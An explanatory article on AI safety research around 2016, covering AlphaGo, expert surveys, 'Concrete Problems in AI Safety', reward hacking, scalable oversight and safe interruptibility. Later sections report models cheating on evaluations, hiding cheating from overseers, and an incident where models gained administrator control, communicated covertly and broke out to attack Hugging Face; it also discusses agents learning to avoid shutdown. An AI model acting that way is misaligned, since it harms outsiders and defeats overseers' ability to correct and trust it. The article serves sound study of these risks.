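# AI safety in 2016: "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and the field's move into universities and company labs

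## AlphaGo, the small field of AI safety, and the dispute over the danger

AI safety is research on preventing artificial intelligence systems from causing serious unintended harm. In 2016 people often used the phrase more narrowly for accident risk, meaning harm from a poorly designed system rather than from misuse. At the start of that year the field consisted of a few small institutes and some sympathetic professors. By the end of it, machine-learning researchers had written a shared list of problems, "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and the field had a new centre at Berkeley and a large funder, the foundation Open Philanthropy. People also argued publicly that year over whether there was anything to worry about.

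### The field before 2016

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, was the oldest of the institutes. The self-taught researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded it under another name in 2000, and its staff worked mainly on the mathematics of how very capable machines would reason. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 to study threats to human survival, including AI.

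Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought AI safety to a wide audience. A superintelligence is an AI far more capable than people in nearly every intellectual field. Bostrom argued that such a system would have reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, since both help with almost any goal. He also argued that its makers might get only one chance to set the goal well. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for research to make AI "robust and beneficial". Thousands of people signed, including Stephen Hawking and many leading AI researchers, and Elon Musk gave $10 million for grants.

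Most of these advocates did not think such machines were close. Two of them wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014) that they expected human-level AI later than AI scientists tended to. They wanted research to begin anyway because they thought the research would take several decades.

### Rewards and wishes

The technical worry starts from how engineers train some AI systems. In machine learning, a program adjusts its own numerical settings in response to data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. One branch, reinforcement learning, trains an agent by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. Engineers write the reward function, which is the rule for calculating the reward from what happens, and the agent finds behaviour that scores well under it.

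Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, described what can go wrong when a system's written objective leaves out things people care about. Suppose the system can affect *n* features of the world and the objective mentions only *k* of them. If pushing one of the other *n* − *k* features to an extreme improves the objective even slightly, a good optimiser will do it, and if people cared about that feature, they lose it. Russell compared the result to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Value alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue what people want, including what they failed to write down.

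### AlphaGo against Lee Sedol

In the board game Go, a player has about 250 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, so nobody can search every line of play. DeepMind, Google's AI company in London, built AlphaGo to narrow the search by looking only at plausible moves and judging positions without playing them out.

In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) first trained a "policy network", which gives each legal move a probability, to imitate human players. It learned from 30 million positions from an online Go server and predicted the human player's move 57% of the time, against 44% for the best earlier system. The team then used reinforcement learning to improve the network by having it play earlier versions of itself. The reward function was very simple, giving zero until the game ended, then +1 for a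 win and −1 for a loss. The improved network won more than 80% of its games against the version trained only by imitation. Last, the team trained a "value network" to estimate the winner from the board alone. They used one position from each of 30 million self-played games, because a network trained on whole games memorised their results.

In a real game AlphaGo combined these networks with a search through simulated continuations. At each step of a simulation it followed the move *a* from position *s* with the highest

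*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *u*(*s*, *a*), where *u* is proportional to *P*(*s*, *a*) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*)).

*Q* is the average result of earlier simulations through that move, *P* is the policy network's probability for it, and *N* is the number of visits so far. The search therefore explored moves with a high *P* early, and the bonus for each move shrank as its visits increased. At the end of each simulated line, the program averaged the value network's estimate with the result of a fast play-out to the end of the game. After the simulations, it played the move it had visited most. The search worked better with the copying network than with the stronger self-trained one, presumably because people consider a wider spread of good moves.

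AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0. Lee Sedol was a much stronger player, and Hyung Gu Lynn noted during Lee's match that top professionals, including Lee, had been confident of an overwhelming human victory. AlphaGo and Lee played in Seoul from 9 to 15 March 2016. AlphaGo won the first three games, lost the fourth and won the fifth, as Hassabis (2016) recorded during the match in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*. AlphaGo's 37th move in game two looked like a mistake to professional commentators, but about a hundred moves later the stone was in exactly the right place. Google put the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000. Lee's 78th move in game four, which turned the game in his favour, had the same odds.

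Silver and colleagues wrote that people had thought a win over a professional was at least a decade away, and several researchers agreed. Francesca Rossi of IBM told Conn (2016), in *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?*, that the field had not expected it so soon. But nobody seems to have polled experts properly beforehand, and in 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita had extended the trend of Go programs and predicted superhuman play within four years, which was off by one year. DeepMind also used far more hardware and staff than earlier teams had, so some of the jump came from those resources rather than from new ideas.

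Russell told Conn (2016), in *AlphaGo and AI Fears*, that nothing in AlphaGo's design was radically new, and that the known techniques "may be more powerful than we thought". He had been hoping for a program that breaks a game into parts as people do, since a machine acting in the real world would probably have to do the same. Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, went further, suggesting that if combining existing techniques could achieve this much, fewer breakthroughs might remain before general AI. Littman (2016), in *Why a Machine Defeating a Human Does Not Signal the Apocalypse*, thought the win was impressive but relatively narrow.

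Yudkowsky (2016), in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*, drew the broadest conclusions from the match. Professional commentators had thought the early games were even because they were looking for a lead in territory, but AlphaGo was rewarded only for winning, by half a point or by more. He argued that a strong optimiser discards whatever people associate with success but did not include in its objective, and that its opponents may not know they are losing until they have lost. Yudkowsky posted this during game three. After AlphaGo played strangely and lost game four, he added a correction saying that the even-looking games might be a quirk of the search method and that the program was probably "superhuman with bugs".

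The correction was justified, and the analogy has a further limit. DeepMind wanted AlphaGo to win, and its reward function correctly rewarded winning. The match was therefore good evidence of how suddenly capability can rise, but very little evidence about whether people can write down what they want in settings messier than a board game.

A week later Microsoft had a different kind of failure. On 23 March it released Tay, a chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Users sent it racist abuse, Tay began posting the same, and Microsoft took it offline within a day. The failure came from letting a system learn from hostile strangers, and it did not require a highly capable system.

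### Etzioni's poll and the reply

Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, thought the press was taking Bostrom's warnings much too seriously, and set out to show that the experts did not share them. In March 2016 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading scholarly society in the field, sent 193 of its fellows an anonymous poll on his behalf. Its single question, reproduced in AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence and asked when "we will achieve" it. Eighty fellows (41%) replied. None expected it within ten years, 7.5% expected it in 10 to 25 years, 67.5% chose "more than 25 years", and 25% thought it would never happen.

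Etzioni published the figures in *MIT Technology Review* on 20 September. He counted anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, combined those answers with the "never" answers, and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

Russell, who had answered Etzioni's survey, wrote a sharp reply with Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale. *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* pointed out that Etzioni had not asked anybody about a threat. Russell had ticked "more than 25 years" and was still worried. Bostrom's case did not depend on an early date either, since *Superintelligence* expressly disclaims one. Dafoe and Russell added that, by Etzioni's reasoning, people should also ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change. They cited a survey that did ask about harm, Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial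 Intelligence* (2016). Among respondents from the hundred most-cited AI researchers, more than half saw at least a 15% chance that the effect of human-level AI would be "on balance bad" or worse.

Dafoe and Russell's logic is stronger than Etzioni's. A researcher's estimate of when superintelligence will arrive does not show how dangerous they think it is. Etzioni's four answer choices also leave out most of what one would want to know about timing, since a fellow who gave superintelligence a 30% chance within 25 years would tick the same box as one who gave it none. But Dafoe and Russell's own evidence is weaker than their tone suggests. Only 29 of the hundred top researchers had answered Müller and Bostrom's survey, and "on balance bad" includes outcomes far less severe than catastrophe. Etzioni's article still supports a smaller claim, that few senior researchers expected superintelligence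 within 25 years, and this was worth telling a public reading alarming headlines. In his published response, Etzioni apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, but conceded nothing on the poll.

Many people heard the argument that autumn in a TED talk by the neuroscientist and author Sam Harris, "Can we build AI without losing control over it?" Harris asked the audience to grant three premises: that intelligence is information processing in physical systems, that people will keep improving their machines, and that humans are nowhere near the peak of possible intelligence. Together, these imply that machines will eventually far surpass us. They don't establish that the machines will harm us, so Harris supported that claim by comparing us to ants, which people do not hate but will destroy when an anthill stands where they want to build. The premises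 include no date, so an AAAI fellow who chose "more than 25 years" could accept all three.

### The 2016 survey of machine-learning researchers

A much better survey was under way in May and June 2016, between the poll and the dispute. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) wrote to all 1,634 researchers they could contact who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015. They got 352 replies, a response rate of 21%. People who did not reply had somewhat more citations and more years in the field, though Grace and colleagues judged the differences small.

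The main question was about "high-level machine intelligence": unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecast was a 10% chance within 9 years and a 50% chance within 45 years, or by about 2061. Respondents with first degrees from Asia forecast a 50% chance within 30 years, while those with first degrees from North America forecast the same chance within 74 years.

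The wording of the question changed the answers about as much as geography did. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), people asked when the chance of machines doing every task would reach 50% gave a median answer of 40 years, while others asked for the chance within 40 years gave a median of 30%. A third version asked about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, before asking when machines could do all occupations, and the answer for a 50% chance rose to 90 years. These answers are inconsistent, because machines that can do every task can do every job. Most respondents evidently had no settled forecast, and the 45-year figure is best read as an average over several ways of asking.

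The answers on risk bear on Etzioni's claim. Respondents divided 100% among five long-run outcomes of high-level machine intelligence, giving a median of 5% to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" and 20% to "extremely good". After reading a short statement of Russell's argument, 70% called the problem at least moderately important, but 63% thought it less valuable to work on now than other problems in AI. Many researchers accepted that the problem existed but doubted that it was time to work on it, which is closer to the real disagreement than what either side described in *MIT Technology Review*.

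There is some reason to doubt the 5% figure. AI Impacts acknowledged that it could be "misuse of small probabilities", and in a 2019 follow-up, *Forecasting AI Progress*, the median fell to 2%. When AI Impacts later polled the field again, half the respondents put the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power at 5% or more. Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president, objected in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that asking in those terms promotes the idea of an existential threat.

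### How the forecasts fared

Grace and colleagues also asked about 32 narrower milestones, some of which can now be checked. The respondents expected much slower progress on mental work than has occurred. They gave AI an even chance of matching the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a very hard mathematics contest for university students, in about 34 years, or by 2050. In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model DeepSeekMath-V2 had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 exam, on which the best student scored 90. A Google model had already reached gold-medal level at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, using an approach that Hassabis (2026) traced back to AlphaGo in *From games to biology and beyond*.

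Respondents expected mathematics research to take even longer. They gave AI a 50% chance of being able, within 43 years (around 2059), to routinely and autonomously come up with theorems and prove them at a level fit for top journals. By March 2026, Hassabis reported, DeepMind's coding agent AlphaEvolve had found a new way to multiply matrices, an operation on which nearly all modern neural networks depend. A single discovery does not meet the milestone, but AI was contributing to mathematics more than thirty years before 2059.

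But respondents were too optimistic about physical work. They expected a robot that could fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothing-shop employee within about six years, and none existed by the end of 2022. So the researchers had misjudged which tasks were hard, rather than simply underestimating AI in general.

Later surveys have brought the dates forward. In October 2023, 2,778 researchers answered nearly the same questions, and the date by which they gave high-level machine intelligence an even chance moved to 2047. The gap between the dates for "all tasks" and "all occupations" stayed at more than sixty years. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that its panel of experts gave, on average, a 23% chance to "rapid" progress by 2030, with AI outcompeting any human software engineer and doing years of research in days or weeks. They gave 28% to a slow scenario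 in which AI remains a useful assistant. The wording of the questions is still a problem. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) criticises how the institute framed its question and warns that the framing matters even more when the answers are presented as probabilities.

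## The five problems of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

In June 2016, six machine-learning researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), an account of AI risk that did not depend on superintelligence. They wrote about accidents, meaning unintended, harmful behaviour that results from designing a machine-learning system badly. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups. Jacob Steinhardt was at Stanford, Paul Christiano at Berkeley and John Schulman at the new research company OpenAI.

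*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* argued that reasoning from extreme scenarios made the discussion needlessly speculative, and that present systems already raised the same problems in a form people could study. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (2016), Olah called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative". In an interview that Conn (2016) published as *Transcript*, Amodei said he found Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's writing thought-provoking but wanted problems that a researcher could test on a real system, revise and test again.

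The authors sorted accidents by the point at which the design goes wrong, and illustrated them with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

| What goes wrong | Problem | How the robot fails |
|---|---|---|
| The designer writes the wrong objective | Negative side effects | It knocks over a vase because that is the quickest route |
| The designer writes the wrong objective | Reward hacking | It covers up a mess instead of cleaning it |
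| The right objective costs too much to evaluate often | Scalable oversight | It throws out somebody's phone because it cannot ask about every object |
| The system behaves badly while learning, or learns from unsuitable data | Safe exploration | It tries a wet mop on an electrical outlet |
| The system behaves badly while learning, or learns from unsuitable data | Distributional shift | It uses factory-strength chemicals in an office |

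Few of these problems were new. Amodei said in an interview that earlier work on them was scattered across unconnected parts of the literature and that much of it predated the recent advances in neural networks.

### Side effects

If engineers reward the robot only for carrying a box across a room, it will knock over a vase in its path to save a second. This is a domestic example of Russell's point about omitted features. The engineers could subtract points for breaking the vase, but the room also has sockets, walls and furniture, and nobody can list everything worth protecting. Amodei and colleagues therefore looked for a general penalty on changing the environment.

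The simplest penalty measures how far the room has moved from its starting state. If *s*₀ is that starting state, *s*ₜ is the state at time *t* and *d* is some measure of distance, the robot would maximise

task reward − λ · *d*(*s*ₜ, *s*₀),

where λ sets the weight of the penalty. But the distance grows no matter who causes the change. When an office worker puts a cup on a desk, the robot loses points, and it can win them back by taking the cup away or, better still, by keeping workers out of the room. A robot with this penalty resists all change, including the changes people want.

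A better penalty compares the room with what it would have been if the robot had done nothing. Engineers can predict the future state under the robot's own policy (its rule for choosing actions) and under a passive policy, such as standing still, and penalise only the difference between the two. This avoids penalising the robot for the worker's cup, which appears in both futures, but still penalises it for the broken vase, which appears only in the future where it acts. The penalty also applies to moving the box, so λ has to be small enough to leave the task worth doing.

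This comparison fails when doing nothing is not passive. A robot carrying a heavy box may drop it if it suddenly stops. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggested using a policy known to be safe but inefficient as the baseline and improving on it. A deeper difficulty is that the distance depends on how engineers describe the state. A spinning fan changes constantly if they record the position of each blade, but never changes if they record only that it is on. The penalty was supposed to replace the designer's judgement about which changes matter, but choosing *d* requires that judgement.

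Another proposal was to penalise the robot's power to cause change, even if it never uses that power. One measure of this is "empowerment", the maximum mutual information between an agent's possible actions and its future state, which is roughly how precisely it can control what happens. Amodei and colleagues showed that this measure would not work as it stood. A button that cuts the electricity to a million homes counts as only one bit of empowerment because it has two settings, while a harmless bystander writing down everything the robot does gives it the maximum. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also pointed to cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine works with a person towards the person's goal, and to research on keeping machines interruptible.

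### Reward hacking and the boat race

A robot that earns points for seeing no mess can get them by closing its eyes instead of cleaning. Amodei and colleagues traced this kind of reward hacking to goals that the robot can only partly observe. The designer wants a clean office, but the robot can check the office only through its cameras, so the designer rewards what the cameras show. In principle, a reward function based on what the robot sees and does can always be equivalent to the true goal, but that function is often far too complicated to use.

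Another cause is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure that tracks success under ordinary conditions stops tracking it once somebody optimises the measure. A designer might notice that a robot usually cleans more when it uses more bleach, and reward it for using bleach. The robot can then earn its reward by pouring bleach down the drain. An agent may also tamper with the reward itself, since a physical device has to compute it. A program that plays a board game could in principle alter the sensor that counts its score. If a person supplies the reward, the agent has an incentive to coerce that person, which makes tampering the most worrying of these causes.

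"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" proposed several defences against reward hacking. One was to make the reward function itself an agent, which would search for situations that the first agent scores highly and a human would score low. But the checking agent has to be more capable, in some sense, than the agent it checks, so the difficulty shifts to building the checker. Another defence was "trip wires", weaknesses that engineers plant and monitor so they can stop an agent as soon as it exploits one. A capable agent might recognise a trip wire, avoid it and cause harm elsewhere.

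Six months later, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) described a real example. In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, players score by hitting targets along the course, and the game does not directly reward progress towards the finish. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the aim of finishing the race. Instead, the trained agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets, timing each pass to meet them as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored on average 20% more than human players.

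DeepMind (2020) classed the targets in CoastRunners as a "shaping" reward, a bonus for steps toward a goal, and noted that such bonuses can change the best strategy unless they are "potential-based". A potential-based bonus assigns each state *s* a value Φ(*s*) and gives Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) for a move from *s* to *s*′ (ignoring any discount for later rewards), so the bonuses on a loop back to the same state add up to zero. The targets in CoastRunners instead gave a reward on every lap, which explains the result.

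OpenAI suggested having the agent imitate human players, adding human feedback, or training it on many similar games so that it learns that the point of a race is to finish. It warned that the last method could also mislead the agent, which might learn from games where leaving the road carries a small penalty and then treat it as minor where the consequences were worse. The failure in the boat race was small and harmless, but the engineers had not planned it, and they had relied on the game's own score as the reward.

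### Scalable oversight and Christiano's proposals

An office manager might ideally reward a cleaning robot based on how happy the user would be after inspecting its work for several hours. Nobody can inspect every room like that, so training has to rely on signals that are easier to check, such as visible dirt.

Amodei and colleagues proposed studying this as "semi-supervised" reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small share of episodes but still has to do well on all of them. They suggested starting with simple control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, and showing the reward on a random 10% of episodes. An agent that used only those episodes would learn slowly. It could also use them to train a second model to predict the reward on the rest, giving less weight to uncertain predictions. The episodes without a visible reward also show how the pole moves.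 In a more ambitious version, the agent chooses when to see its reward. In a video game, for example, it might request the reward for frames where an enemy ship explodes.

The hope for safety was that the agent would learn when the easily obtained signals are misleading. Hiding dirt under a rug makes the user look pleased without raising the true score, so even a few thorough inspections during training give the agent a reason not to do it. This works only if the inspections are good. In an early experiment that Rogero (2026) recounts in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for MIRI, a simulated claw fooled the human observer by hovering in front of a ball it was supposed to grab. Companies later widely adopted learned rewards to train chatbots. People compare answers, a model learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning trains the chatbot to produce answers the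 model rates highly.

In December 2014 Christiano had described a more ambitious answer, an "approval-directed" agent called Arthur with a human overseer called Hugh. Arthur takes the action it estimates Hugh would rate highest if he considered it at length. Christiano expected that a slightly wrong specification would make Arthur unhelpful rather than hostile, because Arthur is not pursuing an outcome of its own.

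Hugh has to choose his ratings carefully. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and that Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh rates the best action 1 and everything else 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives across. Hugh has to rate a safe detour almost as highly as a safe crossing, so that the small risk of disaster outweighs the time saved.

Arthur also takes only actions that look good to Hugh, which limits it to what Hugh can judge. Christiano designed ALBA, his 2016 proposal, to raise that limit in stages. A person first trains a weak system, *A*₁, by rating what it does. Many copies of *A*₁ then work together on each question for a long time, which makes the group slower but more capable than a single copy. Christiano called this step amplification. The group next acts as the overseer for a new system, *A*₂, which learns to produce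 work the group approves of and does it quickly. Each later round repeats the process:

*A*ₙ₊₁ = train(amplify(*A*ₙ)).

The overseer should always be a little more capable than the system it is training. In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano later compared the scheme with AlphaGo's successor, which repeatedly used search to find better moves than its network chose, then trained the network to match them. He hoped that letting an aligned system think for longer could serve the same purpose as the search.

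The main objection was that amplification had to preserve good values while increasing ability, and nobody had shown that it did. *Current thoughts on Paul Christano's research agenda* argued that ALBA rested on a series of merely plausible claims, with no strong model behind them to guide further research. It also noted that ALBA covered only systems that learn, not those that reason in ways learning cannot explain. Christiano replied that learning was the dominant part of powerful AI and posed the harder safety problem, and he has since turned out to be right about the first point. On the main objection, he conceded that he did not expect a formal proof, but hoped for plausible assumptions with very good evidence. That leaves a serious gap, because any flaw that one round's overseer misses becomes part of the next overseer.

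### Exploration and unfamiliar conditions

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" focuses less on new ideas for the last two problems, which machine-learning researchers had already studied at length. Common learning methods explore by choosing some actions at random, which is fine in a video game but dangerous in a helicopter. Engineers can program a helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground, but this approach works only when they know in advance the few things that can go wrong. In other cases, they can train the agent in simulation, or let it experiment only where a person or a trusted program could still rescue it.

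Distributional shift occurs when a system is used on data whose distribution, *p*\*, differs from that of its training data, *p*₀. If the right answer *y* for a given input *x* stays the same, engineers can correct for the shift by weighting each training example by *p*\*(*x*) / *p*₀(*x*). The weights become very unreliable when the two distributions differ greatly, and engineers cannot test the assumption about *y* without labelled data from the new conditions. So Amodei and colleagues also wanted systems that detect when their inputs are too unfamiliar to handle reliably. Amodei gave the example of Google's photo software, which had labelled Black people as gorillas after training mostly on pictures of white people.

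### Reception and criticism

Etzioni liked the paper, though that September he would dismiss the threat from superintelligence. Amodei recalled in Conn's podcast that Etzioni had told the press, "These are the right people asking the right questions." Krakovna (2016), in *New AI Safety Research Agenda From Google Brain*, called the paper a "milestone", though she thought its list was probably not exhaustive. Two years later, Sodhani (2018), in *A Summary of Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, still ranked it among the most important writings in the field. The Future of Life Institute published both assessments and had paid for some of Christiano's research, so Etzioni's approval is better evidence that the paper had reached sceptics.

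Raji and Dobbe (2024) made the most substantial criticism in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, which they first presented at a workshop in 2020. They compared three of the five problems with real incidents. For safe exploration, they chose the Uber test car that killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The software had failed to identify her as she crossed outside a crosswalk, and the operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behavior but rarely did, and federal investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the driver could have overridden the car's automatic steering but had come to rely on it too much.

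Raji and Dobbe illustrated scalable oversight with a cancer adviser built on IBM's Watson, on which a Texas hospital spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law made patient records unavailable, so the system learned from guidelines and journal articles. It could not adapt when regulators approved an important new drug based on results from 55 patients, only four of whom had lung cancer. For side effects, they discussed a lawsuit over Netflix's release of customers' viewing data for a contest to improve its recommendations. They argued that accident research concentrates on what the developer controls and neglects engineering practice, the people who operate a system and the people it affects.

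Some of this criticism is unfair to the 2016 paper. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" set out to discuss one class of risk and explicitly supported work on privacy, fairness and security. A car on a public road also fits the technical meaning of safe exploration only loosely. But the criticism of the paper's definition of an accident is valid. Amodei and colleagues defined an accident as a departure from what the designer intended, so their list leaves out a system that harms other people exactly as its owner wishes. The Uber case also shows that a company can have a working means of oversight and not use it.

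### The problems in today's language-model agents

Reward hacking is now the best documented of the five. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reported in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) that models exploited bugs in its scoring code to get impossibly high scores. Asking the models not to cheat did little to stop them. According to Rogero, METR saw hacking in 80% of runs both with one original prompt and when it added "Please do not cheat", and in 95% when it asked the models to use methods the task's designer likely intended.

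Rates of reward hacking depend heavily on the test. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found exploits in 13.9% of runs with DeepSeek-R1-Zero and in none with two Claude models. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) turns the old trip-wire idea into a benchmark by planting exploitable bugs in 21 games. It found that a model's hacking in one setting did not predict its behaviour in another. Difficulty matters too. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave coding models hard problems in an environment from which the answers could not leak. Nearly all of the models searched for the answers anyway, first in the project's history and then across the file system. Gui thinks they learned the habit in training environments where answers did leak.

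Amodei and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more common as agents and environments grew more complex, which was only partly right. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute reported, in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, that every model it had tested for cheating tried it, but that the rate did not clearly rise or fall with capability. The hacks have, however, become far more elaborate. They can also make a model's ability hard to measure. METR (2026) detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model on the same testing set-up. METR estimates the length of task that a model can complete half the time, measured by how long a person would need. Sol's estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges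 on Scoring Rules*.

An incident in the summer of 2026 involved several of the problems. As Rogero recounts, OpenAI's models spent more than two months exploiting an internal software system during training. They first used it to pass messages to one another and later gained administrator control. OpenAI noticed only when the system crashed in July. It patched the holes and resumed training. Within days the models found another way to communicate, then broke out onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to cheat on their tests. This was reward hacking that harmed outsiders as a side effect, and it was also a failure of safe exploration because the harm came during training. OpenAI's decision to continue training also supports Raji and Dobbe's argument that technical safeguards depend on the organisation running them.

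Oversight has become harder as models take on longer tasks. AISI's models did not reliably admit to cheating when asked, and often left no trace of it in their written reasoning. Researchers at Alibaba's Qwen team warned that the programs that check coding agents' work were beginning to fall behind the agents. Oversight has improved where work is easier to judge. In 2025 Anthropic trained a reward model without human labels that beat its human-supervised counterpart on a standard benchmark. Distributional shift also persists in a new form. When Anthropic used human feedback to correct a model that had learned to cheat, the bad behaviour disappeared from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

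"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mostly describes machines that misbehave because they take instructions too literally. Amodei said at the time that such systems lacked common sense. The models METR tested in 2025 cheated even though they knew their users did not want them to, and they disavowed cheating when asked about it. The paper also did not anticipate that reward hacking could spread into other conduct. Anthropic found in November 2025 that models which learned to hack their rewards also became much more likely to deceive people and to sabotage safety research. Telling a model during training that hacking was acceptable reduced this effect, but researchers still do not understand well why.

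## Mathematical work on human goals, off switches and uncertain reasoning

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" mostly posed problems for others to solve. In 2016, several researchers proved theorems about much simpler machines, beginning with robots that people sometimes have to stop.

### Interrupting a machine while it learns

*Safely Interruptible Agents*, by Orseau and Armstrong, describes a hypothetical warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for the more important job of carrying a box in from outside. Half the time it rains, and a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. Carrying boxes therefore earns only 0.5 on average, and a robot that learns from experience will come to prefer sorting. The designer wrote the right reward function, but the rescues changed the task. Deleting the rainy episodes from the training data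 would probably introduce another bias.

Orseau and Armstrong used a small example to show that a learning agent can also come to avoid interruption altogether. Suppose a reward counts half as much for each step of delay. The agent can stay in a safe state and collect 0.9 at every step, which is worth 0.9 × (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) = 1.8. Or it can pass through a second state and collect 1 at every step, which is worth 2 if nobody interrupts it. In the second state, however, a person may force it to take an action worth 0. If the person does so at least half the time, the second plan is worth no more than 1.75. An agent that takes interruptions into account therefore stays in the safe state, where nobody can interrupt it.

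Orseau and Armstrong's remedy was to treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behaviour and not as something that happens in its environment. After a history *h*, the agent takes action *a* with probability

θ · *I*(*h*) · π_int(*a* | *h*) + (1 − θ · *I*(*h*)) · π(*a* | *h*).

Here π is the agent's own policy and π_int is the policy people impose on it, such as standing still. *I*(*h*) indicates whether the situation calls for an interruption, and θ is the chance that the interruption takes effect. θ should rise towards 1 over time, but it has to start below 1 because an agent that people always stop at the same point never learns what lies beyond it. A policy is safely interruptible if, for any choice of *I* and π_int, some such schedule for θ still lets the agent learn to act as well as it would if nobody were going to interrupt it again.

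Whether an agent has this property depends on a detail of its learning rule. Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard methods that keep an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the long-run reward from taking action *a* in state *s*. When the agent receives a reward *r* and arrives in a new state *s*′, each method moves the old estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning: *r* + γ · max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), taking the best available next action *a*′
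- Sarsa: *r* + γ · *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), where *a*′ is the action the agent actually takes next

Here γ is the discount for delay. If a person forces the robot to stop, Q-learning still uses the best action the robot could have taken, so the interruption does not lower its estimate. Sarsa uses the forced action and gradually lowers its estimates for places where people intervene. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not, though a version of Sarsa is if it draws *a*′ from the agent's own policy when it updates. The proofs assume a finite environment in which the agent can reach any state from any other and keeps exploring.

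Journalists picked up the paper's phrase "big red button" and reported that Google was developing a kill switch for AI, but Orseau and Armstrong assumed that a working switch already existed. They also assumed that the reward function was correct, and showed that using the switch need not distort what certain algorithms learn. An agent that acts as if nobody will interrupt it again has no reason to disable the switch, but also no reason to keep it working. They left open whether "policy-search" methods, which adjust the policy directly, could be made safe in the same way. Companies first train language models to predict text and then usually refine them by reinforcement learning with methods of that family, so the theorems do not cover the systems people worry about most.

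### A game in which only the human knows the reward

A group at Berkeley that included Russell dropped the assumption that the designer can write down the right reward. They started from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what someone is trying to achieve from how they behave. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues pointed out two flaws in having a robot watch people and adopt the goals it infers. First, a robot that watches someone make coffee could end up trying to get coffee for itself. Second, a person who makes coffee efficiently is a poor teacher, since she never shows the robot where the spare beans are or what to do if the pot overheats.

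Their alternative is a game with two players, a human and a robot. At the start, the human learns a parameter θ that determines the reward function, while the robot has only a probability distribution over its value. At each step, both players see the state of the world *s*, choose actions *a*ᴴ and *a*ᴿ, and receive the same reward, *R*(*s*, *a*ᴴ, *a*ᴿ; θ). The shared reward gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn, so the designer doesn't have to program either behavior.

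Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used an office-supplies example to illustrate the value of teaching. A human values *p* paperclips and *q* staples at θ*p* + (1 − θ)*q*. The robot initially considers every θ from 0 to 1 equally likely. The human first makes two items of her choice, and the robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each.

Suppose θ = 0.49, so that she slightly prefers staples. An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples, worth 1.02, instead of one of each, worth 1. The robot sees two staples and concludes only that θ is below 0.5. Its average estimate is 0.25, so it makes 90 staples, which are worth 45.9 to her. If she had made one of each, she would have given up 0.02 on her own turn, but the robot would have concluded that she valued them about equally and made 50 of each, worth 50 to her, or 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

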